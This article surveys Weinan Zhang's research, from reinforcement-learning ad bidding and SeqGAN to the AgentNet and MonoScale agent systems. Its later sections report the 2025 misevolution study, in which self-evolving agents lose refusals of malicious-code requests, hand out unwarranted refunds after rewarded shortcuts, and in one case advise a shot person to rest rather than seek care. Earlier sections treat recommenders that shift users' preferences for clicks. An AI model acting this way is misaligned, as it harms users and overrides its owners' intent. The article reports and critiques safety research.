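# Weinan Zhang on reinforcement learning agents, self-evolving LLM agents and agent safety

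## Zhang's career and his research on reinforcement learning

Weinan Zhang (张伟楠) is a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward over time, and more recently on agents built from large language models. His early papers were about online advertising, text generation and recommendation. His group has since built language-model agents that call software functions and coordinate in networks. In 2025 he co-authored the study that introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes in agents that improve themselves.

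Zhang graduated in 2011 from the ACM Class, an honours programme in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and received his doctorate from University College London in 2016. He returned to Shanghai that year as an assistant professor and became an associate professor in 2020. Shanghai Jiao Tong now lists him as a professor.

Four other researchers, two of them at Harbin Institute of Technology, also publish as Weinan Zhang, so attribution needs care. The bibliography database dblp separates the five and lists the agent papers and the misevolution study under the Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. An older staff page at the university's John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science includes the two 2017 papers discussed below among his publications. He has published a great deal, including nearly 290 conference papers listed in dblp, and wrote most of his work with students and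 collaborators. In this field, the first author usually did most of the work and the last or corresponding author usually supervised it. Zhang is more often listed as the last or corresponding author.

### The basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is about making decisions that change what comes next, whereas much of machine learning is about prediction, such as naming the object in a photograph. The description of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's graduate course *CS7309 Reinforcement Learning Theory and Applications* (2026) draws the same contrast and explains that a decision-maker has to both read the current situation and plan far ahead using feedback. The decision-maker, called the agent, observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, and is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the record of what the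 agent observed and did during one task.

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks in several steps. A self-evolving agent also changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow as it gains experience. In Zhang's early systems, by contrast, people defined the possible states, the possible actions and the source of the reward in advance, and the system learned only which actions to choose. Advertising is a simple example of this approach.

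### Spending a fixed advertising budget

While a web page loads, an exchange auctions its empty ad slot, and software bids on behalf of advertisers. The winner pays the highest competing bid. In a single auction, the best bid is what the slot is worth to the advertiser, which is the value of a click times the chance of getting one. This rule no longer holds when the advertiser has a fixed budget, because money spent on one visitor can't be spent on a better one later.

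*Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Cai, Ren and colleagues, 2017), on which Zhang was corresponding author, treats the whole campaign as one decision problem. The agent starts with a budget B and bids in T consecutive auctions.

- The state has three parts: the number of auctions left (t), the unspent budget (b), and a description of the slot and visitor (x), such as city, weekday and publisher.
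- The action is a bid a, anywhere from zero to b.
- The reward is θ(x), the predicted probability that this visitor clicks, if the bid wins. A losing bid earns nothing.

If the highest rival bid δ is no greater than a, the agent wins, pays δ and moves on with t − 1 auctions and b − δ in hand. Otherwise it moves on with its budget intact. Write V(t, b) for the number of clicks that the best possible policy would expect to collect from that point, and m(δ, x) for the probability that the highest rival bid is δ. The best bid is then the a that maximises

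Σ(δ ≤ a) m(δ, x) · [θ(x) + V(t − 1, b − δ)] + Σ(δ > a) m(δ, x) · V(t − 1, b).

The left-hand sum covers the prices at which the agent wins, and the right-hand sum covers those at which it loses. Winning at price δ is worthwhile exactly when θ(x) is at least V(t − 1, b) − V(t − 1, b − δ), the expected future clicks lost by spending δ. So the agent should bid the highest affordable price at which this still holds. Suppose a visitor has a 0.3% chance of clicking. If paying 50 would reduce the campaign's expected later clicks by 0.002 and paying 80 would reduce them by 0.004, the slot is worth buying at 50 but not at 80, so the right bid lies between the two.

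This method is model-based: the agent plans with an explicit model of how the environment responds. Cai and colleagues decided against learning the policy directly from experience (the model-free approach) because there are too many states, clicks are rare and auctions are noisy, while advertisers already had decent estimates of click probabilities and market prices. They computed V backwards from the end of the campaign and used a neural network to approximate it where the full table would have been too large.

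Their method beat the best existing one by 16.7% on one dataset and 7.4% on another. In a live test on a commercial platform, it improved click performance by 44.7%, but that comparison was with a widely used industry method, not the best existing one. A year later, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) did use a model-free approach, in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*.

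Zhang returned to the general issue in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), written with Fan-Ming Luo, Yang Yu and others. A model lets an agent make mistakes without real-world consequences, but a learned model is always somewhat wrong, so a policy that does well in the model may do badly in the world. Much of the survey examines how large that gap can get and how to learn and use models so that it stays small. It also covers model-based methods for learning from fixed datasets and for settings with several agents.

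### SeqGAN: a reward that is itself learned

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) addresses the difficulty of measuring how natural a poem is, which nobody can count the way an advertiser counts clicks. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2017, again with Zhang as corresponding author.

Language models of the time learned to predict the next token (a word or character) of human-written text. When they generated text, they had to continue from their own earlier choices, which could drift away from the training data, and the errors accumulated. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained differently. A generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real data. For images, the discriminator's error signal shows how the generator should change each pixel slightly. This doesn't work for text, because words are discrete and the generator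 can't change "river" by a small amount. The discriminator also can only score a finished text.

SeqGAN avoids both obstacles by treating text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the generator is the policy.

1. The generator learns from human text in the ordinary way, by next-token prediction. The discriminator gets a first round of training on real text against the generator's output.
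2. The generator writes a complete sequence.
3. For each token in it, the algorithm keeps the text up to and including that token and lets the generator complete the rest N times. The discriminator gives each completion a probability of being real, and the average of these is the token's score. The last token needs no completions, because the text is already finished.
4. A policy gradient updates the generator. In effect it follows the sum, over positions, of ∇ log G(token | text so far) × score, which shifts probability towards tokens whose completions tended to pass as real.
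5. After some rounds the discriminator trains again on fresh output from the improved generator, mixed with an equal amount of human text. Then the cycle repeats.

A single score for the finished text gives little indication of which word was at fault, so in step 3 the algorithm samples many endings from the same beginning to estimate what each word contributed. One might judge a chess move in a similar way, by playing the game out many times from that position.

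Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data, with another network standing in for the real source of text, and then on poems, speeches and music. It beat plain next-token training and the other baselines, including when human experts judged the results. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a review of the field, lists early follow-up work. The method is no longer widely used. Developers of today's large language models also begin with next-token prediction and follow it with reinforcement learning, but they take the reward from other sources, such as human ratings or automatic checks of an answer. The idea of rewarding a text generator with another model's score has carried over. Such a score can be high for bad text. SeqGAN's score measured only whether text passed as human, so a false or useless sentence could still score well.

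### Several agents at once

Reinforcement learning with several agents adds two problems. The first is credit assignment, because a team usually gets one shared reward and no agent can tell from it whether its own action helped. The second is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible combinations.

In response, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) proposed the Multi-Agent Transformer in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*. This paper was less Zhang's project than the two above. Its first author, Muning Wen, was his doctoral student, but Zhang is fourth of seven authors and the corresponding author is Yaodong Yang of Peking University.

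The method rests on an identity about "advantage", which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Put the agents in any order. The advantage of the whole team's joint action equals the sum of the individual advantages, provided each agent's share is measured given what the agents before it have chosen:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A(a₁) + A(a₂ | a₁) + … + A(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

So if each agent in turn picks an action with positive advantage, the joint action is also better than average. The search also shrinks, because the number of candidates is the sum of the agents' options rather than their product. In the example, that means 50 candidates instead of 100,000 combinations.

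Choosing actions one after another, each based on the previous ones, is formally the same problem as writing a sentence word by word. Wen and colleagues therefore used a transformer, the network architecture behind large language models. An encoder processes all the agents' observations, and a decoder outputs their actions in order. The model learns by trial and error in the environment, unlike the earlier Decision Transformer, which learned from recorded data. In tests on StarCraft II, simulated robot bodies, robotic hands and a football simulator, it outperformed strong contemporary methods such as MAPPO and HAPPO. It also adapted from few examples to new tasks with a different number of agents.

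When each agent chooses, the network needs every agent's observations and the choices of the agents before it, which are hard to provide when agents are physically apart or belong to different owners. The order in which agents choose also matters, even though the sum in the identity is the same in every order. A series of individually good choices may not reach the best joint action, and the result can depend on which agent goes first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls agent ordering a key modelling choice because early agents influence later ones. Wen co-authored a 2025 paper on optimising the order.

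The same group surveyed the wider idea in *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), with Wen as first author and Zhang as last. The survey connects sequence modelling to decision-making, sorts existing methods by how they use the transformer, and discusses open problems in theory, architecture and training systems. Zhang also wrote a Chinese textbook, *Hands-on Reinforcement Learning* (动手学强化学习, 2022), with Jian Shen and Yong Yu. It pairs derivations with runnable Python code. It starts with simple slot-machine problems and Markov decision processes (the formal framework of states, actions and rewards used for bidding above), then covers deep Q-networks and policy gradients, and ends with model-based, offline and multi-agent learning.

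### Do recommenders serve preferences or shift them?

In all of this work, the reward is given and the task is to increase it. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), with Yang Yu and Zhang as corresponding authors, examines what a high reward is evidence of. If people click more after a platform changes its recommendation algorithm, the new algorithm may have found what they like, or it may have found a weakness. The paper aims to distinguish these two cases. The journal version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 2024.

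They count a recommender as manipulative if users' preferences change while they interact with it and the change brings the platform more revenue, such as extra clicks. They don't require intent, arguing that the harm to the user is the same without it and that motives are hard to establish in an opaque system.

Measuring this requires knowing what people wanted beforehand, which nobody knows on a live platform, so Zhu and colleagues built a simulation framework called Mirror. It first shows each simulated user every item on its own, with no neighbouring items and no history, and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are that user's favourites. Mirror then collects training data using recommendation strategies whose behaviour is known, trains the algorithms under test on that data, and runs them on the same users. The two main measures are the click-through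 rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. When the click-through rate rises and the favourites' share falls, the algorithm is steering users towards items they did not initially prefer.

A toy example in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues shows the mechanism. A traveller chooses between a fast, expensive option (the favourite), a slow, cheap one, and a decoy slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap one. Moving the cheap option and its decoy above the favourite raises the click-through rate from 0.256 to 0.264 and cuts the favourite's share of clicks from 0.50 to 0.24. With a middling option in place of the decoy, the same reordering cuts the favourite's share about as much, from 0.45 to 0.21, but does not raise the click-through rate, so the gain in clicks depends on the decoy.

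The preprint reports the following figures for three larger simulations. The top and bottom rows for each simulation are reference strategies, one that ranks purely by initial preference and one that pursues clicks.

| Simulated setting | Recommender | Click-through rate | Favourites' share of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search results | Initial preference only | 0.196 | 0.838 |
| | DeepFM, scores items singly | 0.201 | 0.747 |
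| | SetRank, considers the whole list | 0.203 | 0.729 |
| | Click maximiser | 0.232 | 0.550 |
| Artificial topics, 20 rounds | Initial preference only | 0.363 | 0.669 |
| | Network without click history | 0.373 | 0.528 |
| | Network with click history | 0.383 | 0.320 |
| | Long-term click planner | 0.386 | 0.280 |
| Items in online games | Initial preference only | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| | Network, history frozen | 0.464 | 0.697 |
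| | Network, history updated | 0.486 | 0.637 |
| | Reinforcement learning on clicks | 0.552 | 0.568 |

The results consistently show more clicks and a smaller share of them on favourites, but the size of the differences varies a good deal. Both gaps between DeepFM and SetRank are small. A third algorithm, LambdaFM, complicates the comparison because it scores items singly, yet had a lower favourites' share than SetRank (0.719) and a worse score on the paper's own combined measure of manipulation. The differences are much larger with artificial topics, but there the researchers wrote the rules for how users behave.

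The effect of the training data seems more robust. As Zhu and colleagues mixed in more data from the click-seeking strategies, the algorithms generally got more clicks, and fewer of those clicks went to favourites. More powerful models were more sensitive to the mix. In the games setting, the ranking reversed when there was little click-seeking data, and the networks with frozen history were the more manipulative ones. Real platforms usually train new recommenders on the logs of old ones, so manipulative behaviour could pass from one generation to the next without anyone choosing it.

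It is less clear how well this applies to actual people. The paper concludes that "real users" can be heavily manipulated, but the users in its two realistic settings are models fitted to logs of real behaviour. The claim is hard for outsiders to check on a live service because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, nearly all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary. That paper also cites evidence that changes to such algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

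The definition is also open to objection, because it counts as manipulation a case where someone discovers jazz through a music app, comes to love it and listens more, earning the platform money. This matters for the games simulation, where the strategy that ranked purely by initial preference still shifted preferences by 0.65, on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (entirely different). The reinforcement learner shifted them by 0.77, so most of the change happened without any pursuit of clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) handle this better in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They compare the shift that a recommender induces with a range of "safe shifts", such as how users would have changed without the system's interference, and penalise only what falls outside that range.

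## LLM agents built by Zhang's group: function calling and AgentNet

The 2017 bidding agent could only choose how much to bid, whereas an LLM agent can use any software its owner has connected, though it may have only a short text explaining each piece. It acts through function calling, in which the language model writes a structured request containing a function's name and the values to pass to it, and a program runs that function. Zhang's group has worked on making individual calls more reliable and on organising several agents that work together.

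### Hammer and function calling

A function usually comes with a name, names for its inputs, and a plain-language description. In *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for function calling rely too heavily on the names. If `fetch_data` always reads a user database in the training data, the model may choose a function called `fetch_data` for that job even when this one queries an outside service. If `timeout` was always a whole number of seconds, the model may enter 10 where a new function expects the text "10s".

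To fix this, they replaced the names of functions and inputs with random strings of letters and digits in about a third of the training examples, and changed the correct answers to match. This left the description as the only clue to what a function does. They also added 7,500 examples in which no available function fits and the right answer is an empty list, because ordinary function-calling training had made models worse at recognising such cases.

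Zhang's group developed the resulting models, called Hammer, with the phone maker OPPO, and Zhang was one of the paper's three corresponding authors. The largest Hammer model scored 83.92% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard of September 2024, behind only three versions of GPT-4. It averaged 76.21 out of 100 on five other benchmarks, compared with 67.65 for xLAM-7B, a specialised model of similar size.

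The gap was much smaller in the best-controlled comparison, where Lin and colleagues trained Hammer's base model on the original data without masking. That model averaged 74.48, so their additions raised the average by less than two points. The gains at two smaller sizes were similar (2.4 and 1.5 points). With DeepSeek-Coder as the base model, their method scored about seven points more than xLAM-7B, which has the same base. But a different team trained xLAM, and other differences in training may have contributed to that gap.

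The group's later work improved the training data and the way a model searches for the right call. In *LoopTool*, Kangning Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the training data around the model's mistakes after each round. Their model scored 74.93 on a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard, while the model that had generated the data, though four times as large, scored 69.25. In *ToolPRM*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to score each choice within a call, so that a search can drop a faulty call before it is complete.

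### How AgentNet handles a task

In most systems with several LLM agents, a central controller divides the work among agents with fixed roles. In *AgentNet* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Chai and colleagues let the agents pass work among themselves instead. All seven authors were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Zhang was the corresponding author.

Each agent in AgentNet has a router, which decides where a task should go, and an executor, which does the work. Both run on a language model that is not retrained. AgentNet is self-evolving because experience changes each agent's memory, the strength of its links to other agents, and its capability vector, a list of numbers rating skills such as reasoning and language.

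A task goes through the system as follows.

1. **Choice of the first agent.** The system estimates which skills the task needs, writes them as a vector, and sends the task to the agent with the most similar capability vector.
2. **Retrieval.** The router searches its memory for the k fragments most similar to the current task. A fragment records one step that this agent took in an earlier task: the query, the context at that point and the action. The language model reads these fragments as worked examples.
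3. **Routing.** The router can forward the task unchanged, split it, or execute it. If it splits the task, the agent does the part that suits it and sends the rest to the best-matching colleague. It passes on its results but not the reasoning behind the split, so that a mistake in dividing up the task doesn't spread.
4. **Execution.** The executor retrieves k fragments from its own separate memory and produces the answer.
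5. **Updating.** The agents that took part store new fragments, and the system adjusts their capability vectors and links. When a memory is full, the agent's language model compares the new fragment with the stored ones and discards the least useful, considering how often and how recently the agent has used each one and how unusual it is.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order. The correct phrase was "old-fashioned circular green cardboard exercise computer". The first three of five agents forwarded the question. The fourth split it into parts, worked out the standard order of English adjectives and identified the right phrase. The fifth confirmed the answer. A single agent using ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with actions, chose the wrong phrase.

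The example also shows a drawback of the design. A question with two possible answers went through five agents, and three in a row passed it on, so the capability match may be only a rough guide.

### How links strengthen and disappear

Each link from one agent to another has a weight w. After a task has passed along the link, the new weight is

w′ = αw + (1 − α)S,

where S measures how successful the handover was and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. As an illustration, take α = 0.8 and w = 0.60, and let S be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Success raises the weight to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68, and failure lowers it to 0.48. AgentNet periodically removes links whose weight is not above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a single failure would be enough to remove this link. In the network that Yang and colleagues show, every link started at 1.00. With the same illustrative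 settings, such a link would survive three failures in a row (0.51) but not a fourth (0.41).

It is less clear how the weights affect routing, because the formula for choosing the next agent ranks all the other agents by capability match and doesn't include w. Pruning presumably narrows the list of candidates, but the equations don't show this.

### Whether experience helped

Yang and colleagues tested whether the accumulated experience was useful by comparing three agents that had worked through a set of training problems with three that had not. Both groups used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

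| Benchmark | Content | Test problems | Without evolution | With evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 140 | 77.86% | 85.00% |
| BBH | Logic and language puzzles | 100 | 76% | 86% |
| API-Bank | Function calling | 100 | 23% | 32% |

These test sets are small, and each gain amounts to nine or ten extra problems solved. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives differences of 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors, below the usual cut-off for statistical significance of about 2. All three differences are gains, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

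In the paper's main comparison of methods, AgentNet with GPT-4o-mini and three agents scores 29 on API-Bank, not 32. That table gives 32 as the score with Qwen-turbo, so one of the figures may be a copying error. If 29 is right, the gain is six problems. Kostas Skianis (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Ioannina who published a review of the paper, also pointed out that it doesn't make clear whether the researchers ran each experiment more than once.

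That matters because another of their results changed by nearly as much for no obvious reason. On BBH, three identical agents scored 86% and five scored 79%. Either scores vary a lot between runs or adding agents can lower them.

AgentNet's advantage over rival systems also varied by model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini it tied with the best of them on MATH and BBH. With DeepSeek-V3 it beat MetaGPT on MATH by a single problem. With Qwen-turbo it scored 92% on BBH, while the next best system scored 75%.

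### The case for removing the coordinator

Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for doing without a central controller. The first is fault tolerance, because the whole system stops if a central controller crashes or is overloaded, whereas a network of equal agents can send work around one that fails. The second is privacy, because a company or research laboratory may want its agents to cooperate with those of other organisations without sending its data and methods to a shared controller. In AgentNet, each agent keeps its own memory and passes on only what is needed for the next step.

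The paper doesn't test either benefit, though both are good reasons for the design. None of its experiments switches off an agent mid-task or measures how much private information leaks. The robustness section varies the number of agents and the size of their memories, which tests scale. If a task returns to an agent that has already handled it, the published algorithm stops and has no step for producing an answer.

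Skianis similarly criticises the privacy claim and adds that AgentNet assumes every agent is honest and follows the protocol. Agents from different organisations might have reasons to cheat or withhold information. They would also need common communication standards, which the group has written about separately. *Hierarchical Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination with Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Sharing*, a proposed extension of AgentNet, lists the lack of privacy guarantees among the original's limitations.

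The system isn't fully decentralised either, because something has to compare every agent's capability vector to choose the first agent. In a network run by competing companies, it is unclear who would do this or whether every company would agree to publish an accurate list of its agents' skills.

### A system that selects for task score

The formal objective of AgentNet is to find the agents and links that maximise the score on a set of tasks:

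(A\*, E\*) = argmax Eval(A, E; T),

where A stands for the agents, E for their links and T for the tasks. The same standard runs through the rest of the design. Agents keep fragments from successful tasks, links gain weight from successful handovers, and the stated criteria for pruning memory are frequency, recency and uniqueness. None of these rules asks whether an action was safe or whether the user had authorised it. The paper contains no safety test, and its discussion of limitations covers mixed groups of agents and routing in larger networks.

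This omission could lead an agent to reuse an unsafe shortcut. Suppose it completes a refund request quickly by skipping an identity check. If the evaluation measures only whether the customer got the refund, the step goes into memory as a success. The agent then retrieves it for similar requests, and each retrieval makes the fragment look more useful and so less likely to be pruned. Zhu and colleagues had described a related problem in recommenders, where more clicks could mean a worse match with what users had wanted. The 2025 misevolution study later tested the safety of AgentNet's memory.

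### MonoScale: adding agents safely enough to keep the score

AgentNet's drop from 86% to 79% raised the possibility that adding agents can hurt performance. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied that problem directly in a system that, unlike AgentNet, has a central router. Zhang was again the corresponding author, and the paper appeared at ICML 2026.

Shao and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, tools and several steps of work. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, the score fell from 55.8% with five agents to 49.1% with ten. They attribute such falls mainly to the router's lack of experience with the new agents. The router has a short "agent card" for each agent, but a card can be incomplete or out of date, and it may omit the cases where the agent fails. One bad assignment can then ruin a long task. Hammer's training taught models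 to trust descriptions over names, but in this system the descriptions can be unreliable.

MonoScale has the router test each new agent on about 50 practice tasks, which a language model writes to suit that agent. The router tries four plans for each task. The system discards tasks on which all four fail and turns the remaining successes and failures into written rules about when to use the agent and when not to. It rejects rules that can't be reconciled with existing ones. As a fallback, it always keeps the option of an instruction not to call the new agent at all.

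The fallback is the basis of a mathematical guarantee. Write J for the router's expected score over all tasks. After the k-th agent joins,

J(after k) ≥ J(after k − 1).

With the fallback, the router behaves exactly as it did before the newcomer arrived. If the newcomer's presence doesn't affect plans that leave it out, the fallback also earns the same expected score as before. The system then picks the best option from a set that includes the fallback, so its expected score can't be lower than before.

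Shao and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that the guarantee can fail if, for example, an outside service changes while the system is growing. The working system also departs from the theorem because it has to estimate scores from a limited number of practice tasks and can therefore pick the wrong option. In the experiments, the score dipped slightly when the sixth agent joined.

With a small Qwen3 model as router, MonoScale's GAIA score rose from 44.84% with three agents to 55.15% with ten. Without the trial period, it fell to 42.42%. The ten-agent system also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (54.55%), which had only three agents. When the researchers deliberately added faulty agents, MonoScale's score stayed stable, while that of a stronger router, Gemini 3 Pro, fell sharply.

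MonoScale protects the average score, so a new agent could raise it while making some tasks go worse or taking actions that the score doesn't measure. The faulty agents in the test were unreliable rather than hostile, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could corrupt the evidence from the trial period and so bias the router's rules. They cite the misevolution study as a warning about unconstrained self-evolution. They call MonoScale "not a complete safety solution" and recommend that operators isolate new agents, restrict their permissions and include simulated attacks in the trial.

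## The 2025 study of misevolution in self-evolving agents

AgentNet stores whatever led to a good result and reuses it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that learn this way become less safe. AgentNet's memory was one of the systems they examined. They define misevolution as self-evolution that departs from what was intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

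Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory led the study. Shuai Shao and Qihan Ren, the joint first authors, did the work as interns there under Dongrui Liu. Ren was the project lead, and Liu and Jing Shao, also from the laboratory, were the corresponding authors. Zhang is ninth of the eleven authors, and the paper doesn't describe his contribution. His clearest link to it is Shuai Shao, who also led MonoScale. Shuai Shao's website describes an earlier internship with Zhang that included designing a memory system for AgentNet, whose memory the study later tested for safety. The website also names Zhang as adviser for Shao's coming master's degree.

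### The definition

Shao and colleagues describe an agent by four components that can change:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow).

The workflow is the arrangement of steps and model calls through which the agent handles a task. After each task, an evolution function f updates one or more components using the trajectory τ and the feedback r:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

The designer looks for the f that maximises Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over a series of tasks. The function u usually measures performance, so it can fail to reflect a loss of safety, as AgentNet's task score can.

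The paper lists four features that set misevolution apart from other safety problems:

- The risk emerges over time, so a test of the agent as it is today may miss it.
- The agent can create the weakness itself, without an attacker.
- Developers have little control over what the agent learns from, whereas someone fine-tuning a model chooses the training examples.
- Any of the four components can go wrong, and an agent that acts in the world can do real damage when one does.

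### Self-training

In a method called Absolute-Zero, a language model writes its own coding problems, solves them and learns from the results by reinforcement learning, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell for all four, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models refused nearly a third of requests for malicious code before the training, but only 0.6% and 5% afterward.

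The researchers found nothing overtly harmful in the training problems. To see whether the learning method mattered, they collected the correct solutions from one model's self-training and trained the original model to imitate them. The original model's safe rate was 70.5%, which fell to 63.5% after reinforcement learning and to 52.25% after imitation. So the decline doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which agrees with earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to optimise for the task causes the decline, though one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

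The results for SEAgent, a GUI agent (one that operates a computer through the screen), are harder to interpret. After training on tasks of increasing difficulty, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of tests, up from 39.5%. Training removed a refusal in one case, where the original agent refused to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers and the trained agent went ahead. The largest increase, from 18.2% to 71.4%, was on phishing websites. In the paper's example, the original agent clicked on a text box, got stuck and gave up, while the trained agent got further and clicked the dangerous button. The paper calls this a loss of risk awareness, but in that example the original agent had avoided the danger only because it was less capable.

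### Memory and refusals

An agent's behaviour can also change when its model stays the same. The coding agent SE-Agent (unrelated to SEAgent) summarises strategies from past tasks and adds them to its prompt. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 50 software problems, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

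The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the stored strategies. The original prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also instructed it to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task. That instruction may account for some of the drop.

### The refund agent

With AgentNet's memory, the researchers found a different problem, which they call deployment-time reward hacking. The agent uses shortcuts that earned good feedback before but do not serve the user or the owner now. They simulated 100 rounds at a customer service desk, and each round went as follows.

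1. A language model playing a customer reports a problem or asks about a policy.
2. The service agent reads the request along with its memory, which contains the past success rate of each action and examples of successes and failures. It chooses an action, such as explaining the policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund.
3. Another model scores the reply and comments on it.
4. The score and comment go into memory, and the next customer arrives.

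Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. The share of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, when it jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Its memory now linked refunds with satisfied customers, so the agent became more willing to give them.

This is a plausible account of how one rewarded exception can become a habit, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one model and a test of ten requests, and the researchers inferred the cause from the logs without rerunning the simulation with that refund removed. It is also unclear how refunds were scored, because the evaluator prompt printed in the appendix is for a sales scenario. That prompt gives a high score only if the seller lies about a drone. If the refund evaluator was equally one-sided, the agent simply learned the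 behavior that the simulation was set up to reward.

For their main test of reward hacking, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand. They prepared 40 cases, ten in each of four fields, and counted a case as unsafe if the memory led the agent to an inappropriate decision. The following results are from one run.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Unsafe, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
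| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

None of the models gave an unsafe answer without the memory. With the memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about the exchange policy by refunding the customer's latest order. It also advised someone who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because its memory showed that sending people to hospital earned low ratings. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 noted the low ratings but still told the person to call an ambulance.

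Using a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) as the judge seems to be a minor problem, since human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per tested model. The design of the cases matters more. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or higher, and the invented memory gave refunds a 99.5% success rate and explanations of policy 2%, so the agent's instructions and memory both favored the wrong action. The results show that many models follow such guidance, but not how often real experience would become so lopsided.

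Shao and colleagues write that top models, including GPT-5, acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. That fits the average, but GPT-5's own rate in this run was 35%. They also suggest that models are more careful in medicine and finance because the stakes are higher. The finance results support this, but GPT-5 made six unsafe decisions in medicine and none in sales.

### Tools

An agent that writes a small program for one task can save it as a tool for later ones. Each of the study's 25 test cases paired a harmless task with a similar one in which security or privacy mattered. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that chose which columns to remove from customer records by looking for names and phone numbers. It then used the same tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

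Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. It is unclear how much of this comes from self-evolution, because the study didn't compare these results with those of an agent that writes new code for the second task, and language models often write insecure code anyway. In 20% to 40% of cases, depending on the model, the saved tool was sound but the agent misused it. The instructions also promised a million dollars for solving the task and didn't mention security.

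Agents can also adopt tools from outside. Shao and colleagues gave six models 371 software repositories containing hidden malicious code and asked them to package each one as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused the most, 27 (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one. But the prompt told the models to read mainly the project's readme file and to use the code only for reference. The experiment also doesn't fit the definition of misevolution well, because it requires an attacker and doesn't measure how the agent changes over time.

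The paper's introduction reports both results imprecisely. It gives the rate at which agents created and reused vulnerable tools as "over 76%", but 76% was the highest rate for any model. It also gives the failure rate on malicious code as nearly 93%, which was the best model's rate, while the average was about 97%.

### Workflow

AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, ran for 20 rounds to improve how a Qwen2.5-72B agent solved coding problems. The winning workflow had the model write three solutions independently and then choose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On 160 requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

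Shao and colleagues found that the workflow's selection step favoured detailed, complete answers. When a request is malicious, these tend to be the most harmful ones, so the workflow can produce harmful output even though nothing in it looks dangerous. In one case, two drafts only simulated contacting an attacker's server, and the selection step chose the third, which included working code to contact it.

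Choosing among three drafts may also explain much of the drop in refusals. If each draft had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selector always preferred an attempt to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three drafts were refusals. The refusal rate would then be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. This is a rough estimate, because refusals of the same request aren't independent.

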